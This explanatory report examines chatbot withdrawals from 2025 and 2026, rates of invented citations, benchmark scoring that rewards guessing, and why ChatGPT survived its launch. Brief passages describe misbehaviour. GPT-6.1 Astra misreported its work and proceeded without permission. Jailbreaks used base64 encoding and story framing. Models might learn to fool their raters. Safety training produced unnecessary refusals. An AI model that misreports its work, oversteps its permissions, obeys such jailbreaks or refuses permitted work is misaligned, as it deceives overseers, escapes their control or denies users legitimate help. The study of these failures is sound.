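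People disagreed about whether the instructions were to blame. On 9 July Musk partly blamed users, saying Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later, in a post reproduced by Maginative, he said he had spent hours on the system prompt without success because "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, had also suspected the model. In Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, Ringer guessed that the update was an early release of Grok 4, called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids", and said a fix would probably require retraining.

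These explanations are compatible. A system prompt makes some replies more probable, but how much more depends on the model, and another model might have ignored or refused the same instructions. xAI left private chat open, which suggests that it thought the problem was specific to the public bot. To measure how much the old instructions contributed, somebody would need to run the same model on the same posts with and without them.

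Feedback training could have made Grok's instructions more dangerous. RLHF had made InstructGPT more toxic than GPT-3 when OpenAI asked for biased text, and a chatbot that obeys its developer well will also obey a bad system prompt. xAI has said too little about how it trained this version of Grok for us to know whether that happened. Tay had no comparable ability to follow general instructions, so the risk did not exist in the same form for it.

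### Gemma in AI Studio

Around 1 November 2025, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. Gemma is a family of small models that developers can download and run themselves. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), from the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, explains that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against the senator and made up links to news articles to support them. Gemma had also produced false articles about the activist Robby Starbuck.

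Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim* quotes a statement in which Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, a use the company had never intended. Users had to declare that they were developers before using the site. But a developer who asked about Blackburn could have received the same false answer, so Google's explanation covers who was likely to be misled without addressing why the model made things up.

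Gemma's withdrawal closely resembles Galactica's. Google removed the easy way to ask the model questions, but developers could still reach it through their own software, as Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) notes. The likely cause was also similar. A small model had no reliable knowledge of the subject and continued a leading question with plausible text. Google trains the chat versions of Gemma with both instruction tuning and RLHF, but this training did not prevent the fabrication. It is unclear how long Gemma had been giving such answers before Blackburn complained.

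### Cases from 2026

The most informative case of 2026 is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI decided not to release. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company had planned to launch it in October. The model had become less lazy, but it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

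After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had listed deception among the problems that should stop a launch, and in this case it did. The public never used this version, so the case is not a withdrawal. It is unclear which part of the training caused the problem. Rewarding finished tasks to make a model more persistent could plausibly also teach it to proceed without permission or to claim more than it has done, but that is a guess.

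Apple removed Talkie, a Chinese-developed app for chatting with AI characters, from its App Store worldwide on 25 November. *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (Sorace, 2026) reports that the app had 11 million monthly users and that its characters had allegedly sent sexual messages to children. Apple gave sexual content as the reason, according to AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (2026). In early December, Amazon stopped selling several chatbot toys after tests found disturbing content and dangerous advice, according to International Business Times UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers* (2026).

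We can't infer much about feedback training from either removal. A character app or toy adds its own persona and rules to a language model, and those can undo careful training by the model's developer. The maker may also have wanted a permissive chatbot, as Scatter Lab apparently did with Zeta. Unlike Microsoft and Meta, which took down Tay and Galactica themselves, Apple and Amazon cut off products that other companies had made.

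### Causes, and the missing count

The table sorts the cases by their most likely main cause.

| Likely main cause | Case | Time before the company acted | What it withdrew or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback training | GPT-4o update, 2025 | 3 days after the rollout began | The update |
| Too little feedback training (unconfirmed), made worse by long chats | Bing Chat, 2023 | 10 days | Long conversations |
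| System prompt, with the model's part disputed | Grok, 2025 | About 16 hours | Public replies on X |
| Fabrication by the base model that later training did not remove | Gemma, 2025 | Unclear | Access through AI Studio |
| Training of an undisclosed kind | GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Before release | The planned launch |
| Unclear | Talkie and AI toys, 2026 | Unclear | Sale or download through one shop |

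Users contributed to several of these cases, but there is no good evidence that any of them involved a coordinated attack like the one on Tay. The problems with the GPT-4o update arose without hostile users.

Lists like this one are easy to assemble because journalists have already found and reported the incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents built from news articles. Its entry on Gemma, *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* (2025), includes an AI-generated summary and a reason for calling the event an incident, but not how many questions people had asked Gemma or how many of the answers were false.

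Without those numbers, a list of failures can still disprove sweeping claims. One GPT-4o update refutes the claim that more feedback always makes a chatbot better, and Grok refutes the claim that modern chatbots no longer praise Hitler in public. A list can also reveal causes that developers should test for. It can't show whether failures are becoming rarer or which company's chatbot is safest, because a chatbot with more users has more chances to fail.

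BlenderBot 3, released in 2022, had about 15,000 recorded conversations a week, while ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each of those users had just one conversation a week, and one conversation in a million went badly enough to make the news, ChatGPT would produce 500 such conversations every week. At the same failure rate, BlenderBot 3 would have produced one about every 15 months. Regular ChatGPT scandals could therefore be consistent with a far lower failure rate than BlenderBot 3's.

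The number of scandals does not closely track the number of failures. Journalists lose interest in a kind of failure once it is familiar, and when a chatbot flatters one person in private, nobody else sees the conversation. To estimate a trend in failures, researchers would need random samples of conversations from each chatbot, judged by people using the same definition of a bad reply.

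## Invented facts and citations since Galactica

Chatbots still invent scientific references, the problem that ended Galactica's demo in 2022, although developers have reduced it. In a 2026 test of 26 models without web search, the best model invented a reference in about a tenth of its responses and the worst in nearly all of them. Chatbots that look papers up can do better still.

Researchers have counted chatbots' invented references since 2023. These counts require less judgement than most measures of chatbots, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. The results still depend heavily on the request, because a chatbot will do better when it can choose what to cite than when it must find the source of a particular sentence.

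### The share of invented references

In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. The standard versions of both models could not search the web at the time. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%, figures that Naser (2026) uses as a baseline in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*. Among the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had a substantive error, such as the wrong volume or page number, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

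The same paper describes a 2024 experiment similar to one Taylor's team had run on Galactica. Researchers hid the citations in 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to suggest the missing references. Between 32% and 36% of the papers the models suggested did not exist.

Models invent more references on less familiar subjects, as Galactica did. For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental disorders. It invented 35 of 176 references, or 19.9%. The rate was 6% for major depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which is less well known.

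Naser asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and collected 69,557. The share counted as invented ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Every model produced more invented references when prompted for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work, probably because classic papers appear more often in training text. Naser counted near matches as invented, but 71 of 75 near matches in a checked sample were real, so these rates are somewhat too high.

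Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models released between 2023 and 2026 to supply it in full. Software searched four indexes for every title, and a person reviewed the close matches. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that was in none of the indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

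Even when the paper was real, the models often got the first author right but invented the others. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model, got every detail right in only 54.6% of its responses.

*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports a much lower rate, using questions based on orthopaedic treatment guidelines. The default version of ChatGPT-5 invented 195 of 2,736 references, or 7.1%, although fewer than half of its references were entirely correct. Ordinary ChatGPT can search the web, which may explain part of the difference.

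| | Request | Models | Sample | Invented | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder, 2023 | Literature reviews on 42 topics | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 636 references | 55% and 18% | No |
| Linardon and colleagues | Reviews on three mental disorders | GPT-4o | 176 references | 19.9% | Unclear |
| Naser | References on topics in four fields | Ten models | 69,557 references | 11.4% to 56.8% | No |
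| Topaz and colleagues | One missing reference in a biomedical passage | 26 models | 24,518 responses | 10.2% to 98.4% | No |
| *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* | Questions from orthopaedic guidelines | ChatGPT-5 | 2,736 references | 7.1% | Probably available |

We can't read these rows as a trend because the tasks differed. The 2026 models' 35.3% is worse than GPT-4's 18% in 2023, but they had to find a source for a specific passage, while GPT-4 could fill its reviews with famous papers.

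Comparisons within one test are more useful, and in most of them the newer model did better. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and in Naser's test GPT-5-mini invented 11.4% of its references, compared with 45.3% for the older GPT-4o-mini. But Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5, whose rate was 48.8%.

### Why feedback training may not stop invention

Part of the problem starts in the base model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model has to memorise them and can't learn them from regularities as it learns spelling. They expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthday facts in its training text appear exactly once, even when the text contains no errors.

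The reasoning uses an estimate by Alan Turing. When many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. If a fifth of the birthdays in a model's training data appear only once, the model will therefore be asked about many people whose birthdays weren't in the data. It has learned that a date belongs in that position, so it writes one. The title of an obscure paper is a similar kind of fact.

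RLHF could train the model to write "I don't know" instead, but only if raters prefer that reply. Suppose a chatbot invents half of its references and raters look up one in five. They will catch an invented reference in 10% of replies. If they otherwise prefer a complete reference to "I don't know", they will choose the reply with the reference in 90% of comparisons, and training will make such replies more common. If they checked every reference, they would choose that reply in only 50% of comparisons.

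Feedback works better when raters can see the mistake. This may be why OpenAI's training of InstructGPT halved the invented details in tasks such as summarising, where raters could compare the output with the source document. Kalai and colleagues credit RLHF and related methods with making models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which raters are more likely to recognise than a false page number.

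Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at judging what it knows. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, and matched it less closely afterwards.

### The case against scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame for what remains on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right:

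- With ordinary scoring, a guess earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 on average, and "I don't know" earns 0.
- If a wrong answer costs a point, a guess earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4, and "I don't know" still earns 0.

With ordinary scoring, a model that always guesses will beat an equally knowledgeable model that sometimes answers "I don't know", so a developer who picks the version with the best scores will pick the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

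"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it must be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at 50% and 9 points at 90%, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above the threshold. The paper recommends that the main benchmarks adopt this rule, because a separate test for false answers has little influence if all the well-known ones still reward guessing.

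One objection to the theory behind the argument, noted in *Innovation* (2026), is that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala has no notion of truth beyond the training documents. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it writes something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 paper partly avoids this problem by separating valid statements from errors and assuming that all the training text is valid. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when the training text contains false statements.

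Penalizing wrong answers also has a drawback, because a model can score fairly well by refusing to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. They acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth out of 36.

The argument about benchmarks also has not been tested directly. Kalai and colleagues show what the scoring rewards, but they did not train two copies of a model under different scoring rules and compare them. Developers can look at more than benchmark scores, so we don't know how much less models would guess if the scoring changed.

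### How often current models guess

Jackson and colleagues work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Their benchmark has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The models cannot search the web and are told to answer only if they are confident.

The company's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered partly. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. The table compares the two measures for four models from the 2025 test. The two middle columns follow from the published accuracy, hallucination rates and scores.

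| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 gave the same number of correct answers, but GPT-5 answered about ten more questions in every hundred wrongly. Haiku gave the fewest wrong answers and also the fewest correct ones. It did worst in Naser's citation test, where the prompts asked for references without this warning against guessing. The tasks also differed, but a model that avoids guessing when warned may still invent a source when simply asked for one.

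Hallucination rates still differ widely among leading models. In Artificial Analysis' tests of October and November 2026, they ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*) to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). When the models didn't answer correctly, Gemini 4 Argon nearly always declined or gave a partial answer, while GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer more often than not.

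But GPT-6.2 Astra also answered more questions correctly than every other model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so its 59% hallucination rate applies to relatively few questions. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best overall score, yet its hallucination rate was almost as high. At maximum effort, it got 79% of the questions right and had a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrong, which is roughly 57% of those it didn't get right.

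The small model LFM3-1.7B had a rate of only 8%. A low rate helps someone who needs to know when to look elsewhere, but a model can achieve it while knowing very little.

### Size, abstaining, search and RLHF

Larger models from the same developer tend to cite real papers more often. In the tests by Topaz and colleagues, each developer's smallest model supplied the fewest real papers with a working identifier. Alibaba's Qwen3 models supplied one in 0.9% of responses at 8 billion parameters and 12.9% at 235 billion. Naser found that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick invented 33.5% of its references and the smaller Llama 4 Scout 49.4%. Larger models can memorise more rare facts, but even the largest Qwen3 model failed most of the time.

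A model can give fewer false answers by abstaining more often, even if it gains no knowledge. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a hallucination rate 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Accuracy hardly changed, at 55.9% and 55.3% in a table by Artificial Analysis. The new model thus gave about 17 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions without answering more of them correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a similar change for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, and only a modest gain in accuracy. These results show that models can guess less, but not which part of the training was responsible.

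A model also has to decline the right requests. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention in the citation test by Topaz and colleagues, 10.2%, mainly because it declined 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of its references, so it was not reliably declining the requests it would have got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented only 13.0%.

Search addresses invented citations directly, because the chatbot can look up a paper instead of generating the reference from memory. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* compared answers about a urological operation on children. All 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot that searches the literature, were real. DeepSeek invented 13 of 39 and GPT-4o 5 of 33. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented none of its 40, but 34 of them were general mentions of guidelines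 that named no particular document. The sample is small. A chatbot that invented 5% of its references would still have about a 9% chance of giving 47 real ones in a row.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of search either, since the systems use different models. A cleaner experiment would give the same model the same requests with search on and off.

Models that use search can also get citations wrong. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database may corrupt the details as it copies them. Topaz and colleagues recommend taking the whole record from the database instead of letting the model fill in the authors. The reference would then be accurate, but the paper might still not support the claim. On ALCE, a test of citations in long answers, even the best systems fully supported only about half of their answers with citations.

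Repeating a request is an easy first check on a citation, because invented titles tend to change from one attempt to the next. Naser found that a reference was real 88.9% of the time when one model gave it at least twice, and 95.6% of the time when at least three models cited it.

The effect of RLHF is the hardest to isolate. These citation studies tested finished chatbots, which generally have both instruction tuning and some feedback training, and did not compare them with versions of the same models before RLHF. The results therefore can't show how much worse the models would have been without it. But many of these models often invented references, so feedback training does not reliably prevent the problem.

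### Invented references in published papers

Authors have been putting these references into their papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched scholarly databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some references match nothing because of formatting errors or obscure sources, and their share was stable until late 2022. The team counted only the rise above that level as invented.

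By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly holds papers in social science and law. If the trend continued through December, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Most of the affected papers had only a few, so the invented references came from many authors rather than a handful with entirely fake bibliographies.

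An audit by Topaz's team, published in The Lancet, found far fewer fake references than Zhao, Wang and colleagues, who estimated 8,140 for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. The audit checked 97.1 million references in papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 probable fakes, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.

The methods probably explain much of the gap. Topaz's team flagged individual references, typically ones whose identifier led to an unrelated paper, so it could easily miss an invented reference with no identifier. The larger estimate includes any unusual rise in unmatched references since 2022, whatever the cause. For example, if authors had started citing more sources that the databases don't cover, some of those would be counted as invented.

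Both teams found a steep increase from mid-2024. In the Lancet audit, one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

This increase could happen even if chatbots were improving. If a new model invents references half as often but authors take four times as many from it, the number of invented references doubles. Invented references also reach publication only when authors fail to check them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verified references from AI, yet 42% copied them without checking.

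Editors catch some of the remaining fake references. One editor of the Review of International Political Economy told Nature that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of them. But Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in papers submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. When they traced bioRxiv preprints to the published versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

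In 2022 Michael Black warned that authors would copy Galactica's false references from one another. Google Scholar now lists a growing number of papers that apparently don't exist and appear only because other papers cite them, so a listing there no longer proves that anyone wrote the paper.

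## What changed besides training

Feedback training was one of many differences between ChatGPT and the three systems that had embarrassed Microsoft and Meta. ChatGPT also had a newer base model, a vaguer purpose, different users and a developer with less reputation to lose. Anyone who ignores these differences when comparing the systems will attribute their effects to feedback training. OpenAI's own staff could not fully explain why the launch went so well.

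### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview on 30 November 2022, 13 days after Meta took down the Galactica demo. According to an account that Willison (2023) reprinted, the launch was so quiet that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice it. Some who knew reportedly bet on how many people would use the chatbot in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

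OpenAI published a list of ChatGPT's faults on launch day. The model gave plausible but made-up answers, responded to ambiguous questions without clarifying what the user meant, and sometimes followed harmful instructions. It could also reply that it didn't know something, then answer correctly when the user reworded the question. Training it to be more cautious was not a simple fix, because it made the model decline questions it could answer. Training on written examples can teach a model to state facts it hasn't learned, because trainers write replies from their own knowledge, while the best reply depends on what the model has learned.

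To show progress, OpenAI published two replies to a request about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then described an imaginary visit anyway. Galactica's users had exploited the same tendency to accept false premises when they asked about bears in space.

However, OpenAI had chosen that example, and on the same day a user got ChatGPT to write about the health benefits of crushed glass. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) quotes Gary Marcus's reaction: "Who needs Galactica when have ChatGPT?" Galactica had written fake literature reviews on the same subject, but ChatGPT's failure was milder because the user had asked for a story in a nonfiction style.

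More reports followed within two weeks. Steven Piantadosi, who studies language at the University of California, Berkeley, asked ChatGPT for a program to decide whether a person should be tortured. According to The Intercept (2022), the code returned yes for people from North Korea, Syria or Iran. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* describes another program that rated scientists by race and gender and favoured white men. ChatGPT also refused to explain how to break into a house, but gave instructions when the question came from a character in a story.

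Fabrication was just as easy to find. *ChatGPT Successfully Imitates a Talented Sociopath with Too Many Lawyers* (Baker, 2022) described term papers that cited nonexistent New York Times stories. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* reported that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers because too few were correct.

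### Why OpenAI left it online

Faults like these had led Microsoft to withdraw Tay and Meta to withdraw Galactica, but OpenAI had already decided to accept them. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made the chatbot. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said that fabrication had been their biggest concern. But similar models were already public, so the team thought ChatGPT only had to be better than those. The team's "limited evaluations" suggested that it was a bit more factual and a bit safer.

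That is a low standard. Meta could have kept the Galactica demo open under it, since Galactica had been less toxic and slightly more truthful than comparable models in its developers' tests. The standard also doesn't account for the size of the audience.

Before ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's staff and some outside groups tried to make it misbehave, whereas Microsoft had designed its stress tests of Tay to make conversations pleasant. OpenAI had also updated ChatGPT several times by March 2023, so the ChatGPT that people remember as surviving its launch was several successive versions. For these updates, OpenAI trained it on jailbreaks that users had found and used one chatbot to attack another.

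ChatGPT's makers did not think it was much more capable than OpenAI's earlier models. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven that the same basic models had been available to software developers for almost a year. Schulman said the models' scores on standard tests did not differ substantially. Liam Fedus, who also worked on ChatGPT, said OpenAI had used the same language model as InstructGPT and a similar training method. That model was presumably a later version than the one in Ouyang's paper, which started from GPT-3. The team had also added examples of conversation, which had a larger effect than they expected.

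If the earlier models also had RLHF, RLHF alone cannot explain why ChatGPT became famous and they did not. But VentureBeat quotes a post by the company Scale that describes OpenAI's text-davinci-003, released two days before ChatGPT, as a true RLHF model. Its predecessor had only supervised fine-tuning, on human-written examples and highly rated model replies. Some models that developers used during 2022 therefore had feedback training but no reinforcement learning. Even so, the conversational format and the free website were clearly new, and Leike admitted that the team did not understand what had made the chatbot so popular.

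### Which way each difference points

The table shows how each difference would probably affect a comparison if feedback training had done nothing. "Better" means the difference would make ChatGPT look better than the earlier system.

| Difference | Compared with Tay | Compared with BlenderBot 3 | Compared with Galactica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer base model | Better | Better, mainly on sense and accuracy | Probably better |
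| Private chat | Better | No difference | No difference |
| Safety classifiers | Unclear | Worse | Unclear |
| Warnings and stated purpose | Little difference | Little difference | Better |
| Type of user | Better | Probably better | Unclear |
| Number of users | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Developer's tolerance of bad publicity | Better | Little difference | Better |

A stronger base model encodes more knowledge and loses track of a conversation less often, so a simple comparison would credit RLHF with some of the improvement that came from the base model. It is less clear that a stronger base model produces less abusive text. In Meta's tests of Llama 2, making the base model ten times as large did not reduce toxic text. It is also uncertain how far ahead OpenAI was. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI.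 Then came ChatGPT* (2023) that OpenAI's technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's, and he gave more weight to its two years of human feedback.

Private chat matters only when comparing ChatGPT with Tay. Anyone on Twitter could see Tay's posts, but a bad reply from ChatGPT stays private unless the user shares it. If one user in a hundred shared theirs, 1,000 bad replies would produce ten public ones. BlenderBot 3 and Galactica also answered on their own websites, and people still took many screenshots of their bad replies.

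Filters probably hid more of BlenderBot 3's failures than of ChatGPT's. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, complained in January 2023 that BlenderBot 3 had been boring "because it was made safe", for example by changing the subject when users asked about religion. ChatGPT would write a prayer for a rabbi or discuss alleged falsehoods in the Quran. In early 2023, Popular Science found BlenderBot 3 still online and more constrained than ChatGPT. Comparing only the replies users saw would therefore understate how much better ChatGPT's underlying model behaved. LeCun's explanation is incomplete, however, because annotators had judged about one in six of BlenderBot 3's messages bad, mostly for being nonsensical or ignoring the user.

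A system's stated purpose matters more than warnings, which can't explain much because Meta had put them on both of its demos. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that a single factual error had become a big issue for Google and Microsoft because people expect search engines to be right but expect less of a playful chatbot. Galactica faced the stricter expectation because Meta presented it as a way to find scientific knowledge. OpenAI also ran a contest for reports of ChatGPT's faults, with prizes of up to $500 in credit. None of this makes false answers rarer, but it makes people less likely to call one a scandal.

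The type of user is the hardest difference to correct for, because training can affect who uses a chatbot. BlenderBot 3 offered little except conversation, so provoking it was one of the more entertaining things to do with it. ChatGPT could also write code and essays, which probably attracted many people uninterested in provoking it. If RLHF made the chatbot useful and its usefulness attracted friendlier users, part of the drop in bad replies is an indirect effect of RLHF. Comparing replies to the same messages, as Zheng's team did with 50 jailbreaks, is the right way to measure how a model responds to a given message, but it leaves out any benefit from attracting different users.

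ChatGPT had a million users within five days, while Meta recorded about 228,000 conversations with BlenderBot 3 in 15 weeks. ChatGPT's users therefore had far more chances to find an embarrassing reply, and Schulman remembered Twitter filling up with screenshots.

OpenAI could also withstand bad publicity more easily. A Google employee said in The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public saw OpenAI as having "fewer sins to pay for" than the established companies. Public relations staff at Meta reviewed some projects before release, according to a person familiar with the company's internal discussions. *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'* (Carpenter, 2023) notes that many observers thought Google was moving more slowly because it had more reputation to lose.

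Meta became more careful after Galactica. When it released Llama in February 2023, researchers had to fill out a form to get access. LeCun blamed this on the "vitriol" over Galactica, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). OpenAI already had a justification for releasing an imperfect model and fixing it later, because *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) had described its safety research as iterative and empirical. ChatGPT was also a hit, and by January 2023 Microsoft was reportedly investing another $10 billion, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to keep the chatbot online however often it failed.

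### How good Tay would have had to be

Tay sent 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, or 100 a minute. Nobody outside Microsoft knows what share was inappropriate, but the table applies other rates to the same number of tweets to show how small a share could still cause a scandal. The first two rows use rates that Xu and colleagues measured for BlenderBot 3, and the others use hypothetical rates.

| Share of tweets that are inappropriate | Expected number in 96,000 | Average time between them |
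|---|---|---|
| 1.1% (BlenderBot 3's annotator rate) | About 1,060 | 55 seconds |
| 0.1% (BlenderBot 3's user flag rate) | 96 | 10 minutes |
| 0.01% | About 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 0.001% | About 1 | About 17 hours |

A chatbot whose replies annotators judged inappropriate a fiftieth as often as BlenderBot 3's would have been a great improvement by the standards of 2022. In Tay's place, it would still have posted about 21 inappropriate tweets, one every 45 minutes. Journalists and others were looking for such tweets, and a few screenshots would have been enough to produce the same headlines.

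A chatbot would have an even chance of sending Tay's 96,000 tweets without an inappropriate one if its probability of failure per tweet, p, satisfied (1 − p)^96,000 = 0.5. That gives p = 0.0000072, or one inappropriate tweet in about 138,000, a rate roughly 1,500 times lower than BlenderBot 3's. The calculation assumes that failures are independent. Since they tend to cluster in the same conversations, a chatbot with a somewhat higher failure rate might have had the same chance. But Tay's users were probably more hostile than BlenderBot 3's, and any inappropriate text they dictated through "repeat after me" would have added to the failures.

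Annotators would have counted mild insults as inappropriate, as well as praise for Hitler. But even if only one in 20 inappropriate messages was shocking enough to make the news, the first row would still give 53 newsworthy tweets in a day. We can therefore infer little about Tay's failure rate from its scandal, and a scandal involving a modern chatbot doesn't prove that the technology hasn't improved.

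### The case that steering models is easy

Some AI researchers cite these chatbots as evidence about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They argue that if developers could turn a base model into a mostly polite assistant with a little extra training, more powerful systems may be manageable too.

Leike made this case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, five days after ChatGPT's launch. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had needed only about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 training episodes, in each of which the chatbot writes one reply and the reward model scores it. Leike pointed out that people could have rated all 300,000 replies. At a minute each, that would have taken 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of work for one person. Contractors preferred the resulting model to one without this training that was more than 100 times its size.

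Contractors' preferences did not measure safety. InstructGPT was as toxic as GPT-3 on ordinary requests. Leike acknowledged that these preferences missed unsafe replies, and he expected that models would eventually learn to fool the people judging them.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT mainly to be helpful, and it became more helpful even to people who wanted abusive text. That supports Leike's claim that a moderate amount of training can change a model's behavior a lot. When Meta trained Llama 2 for safety as well as helpfulness, the model produced almost no toxic text in Meta's test. It was still difficult to decide what to reward and to notice when the reward left something out.

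### The case that developers lack control

In December 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander drew the opposite conclusion from ChatGPT. OpenAI had very much wanted a chatbot that journalists couldn't trick into saying racist things. It hired talented people and used the best method available, yet the public got around the safeguards within days. Some of the failures were unlike anything a person would do. For example, ChatGPT would refuse to explain how to hotwire a car when asked in plain English, but would answer when the request was written in base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits. It could also explain why a request was wrong and then comply.

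Alexander compared this with an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety group that had tried to stop a story-writing model from describing violence. The group had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad replies to halve the failure rate. If every further 6,000 halved it again, ten rounds would cut failures about a thousandfold with 60,000 examples. But each round would make the remaining failures rarer and so harder to find. If testers searched at random, the tenth round would take 512 times as many attempts as the first.

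Alexander also thought that RLHF might only replace one fault with another. Penalising unhelpful answers encourages a model to make things up, penalising fabrication may encourage it to state offensive truths, and penalising offence encourages it to evade questions. Anthropic and Meta later found in experiments that training against harmful replies led to unnecessary refusals, which partly supports this view. But Meta largely avoided the problem in its small BlenderBot models, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

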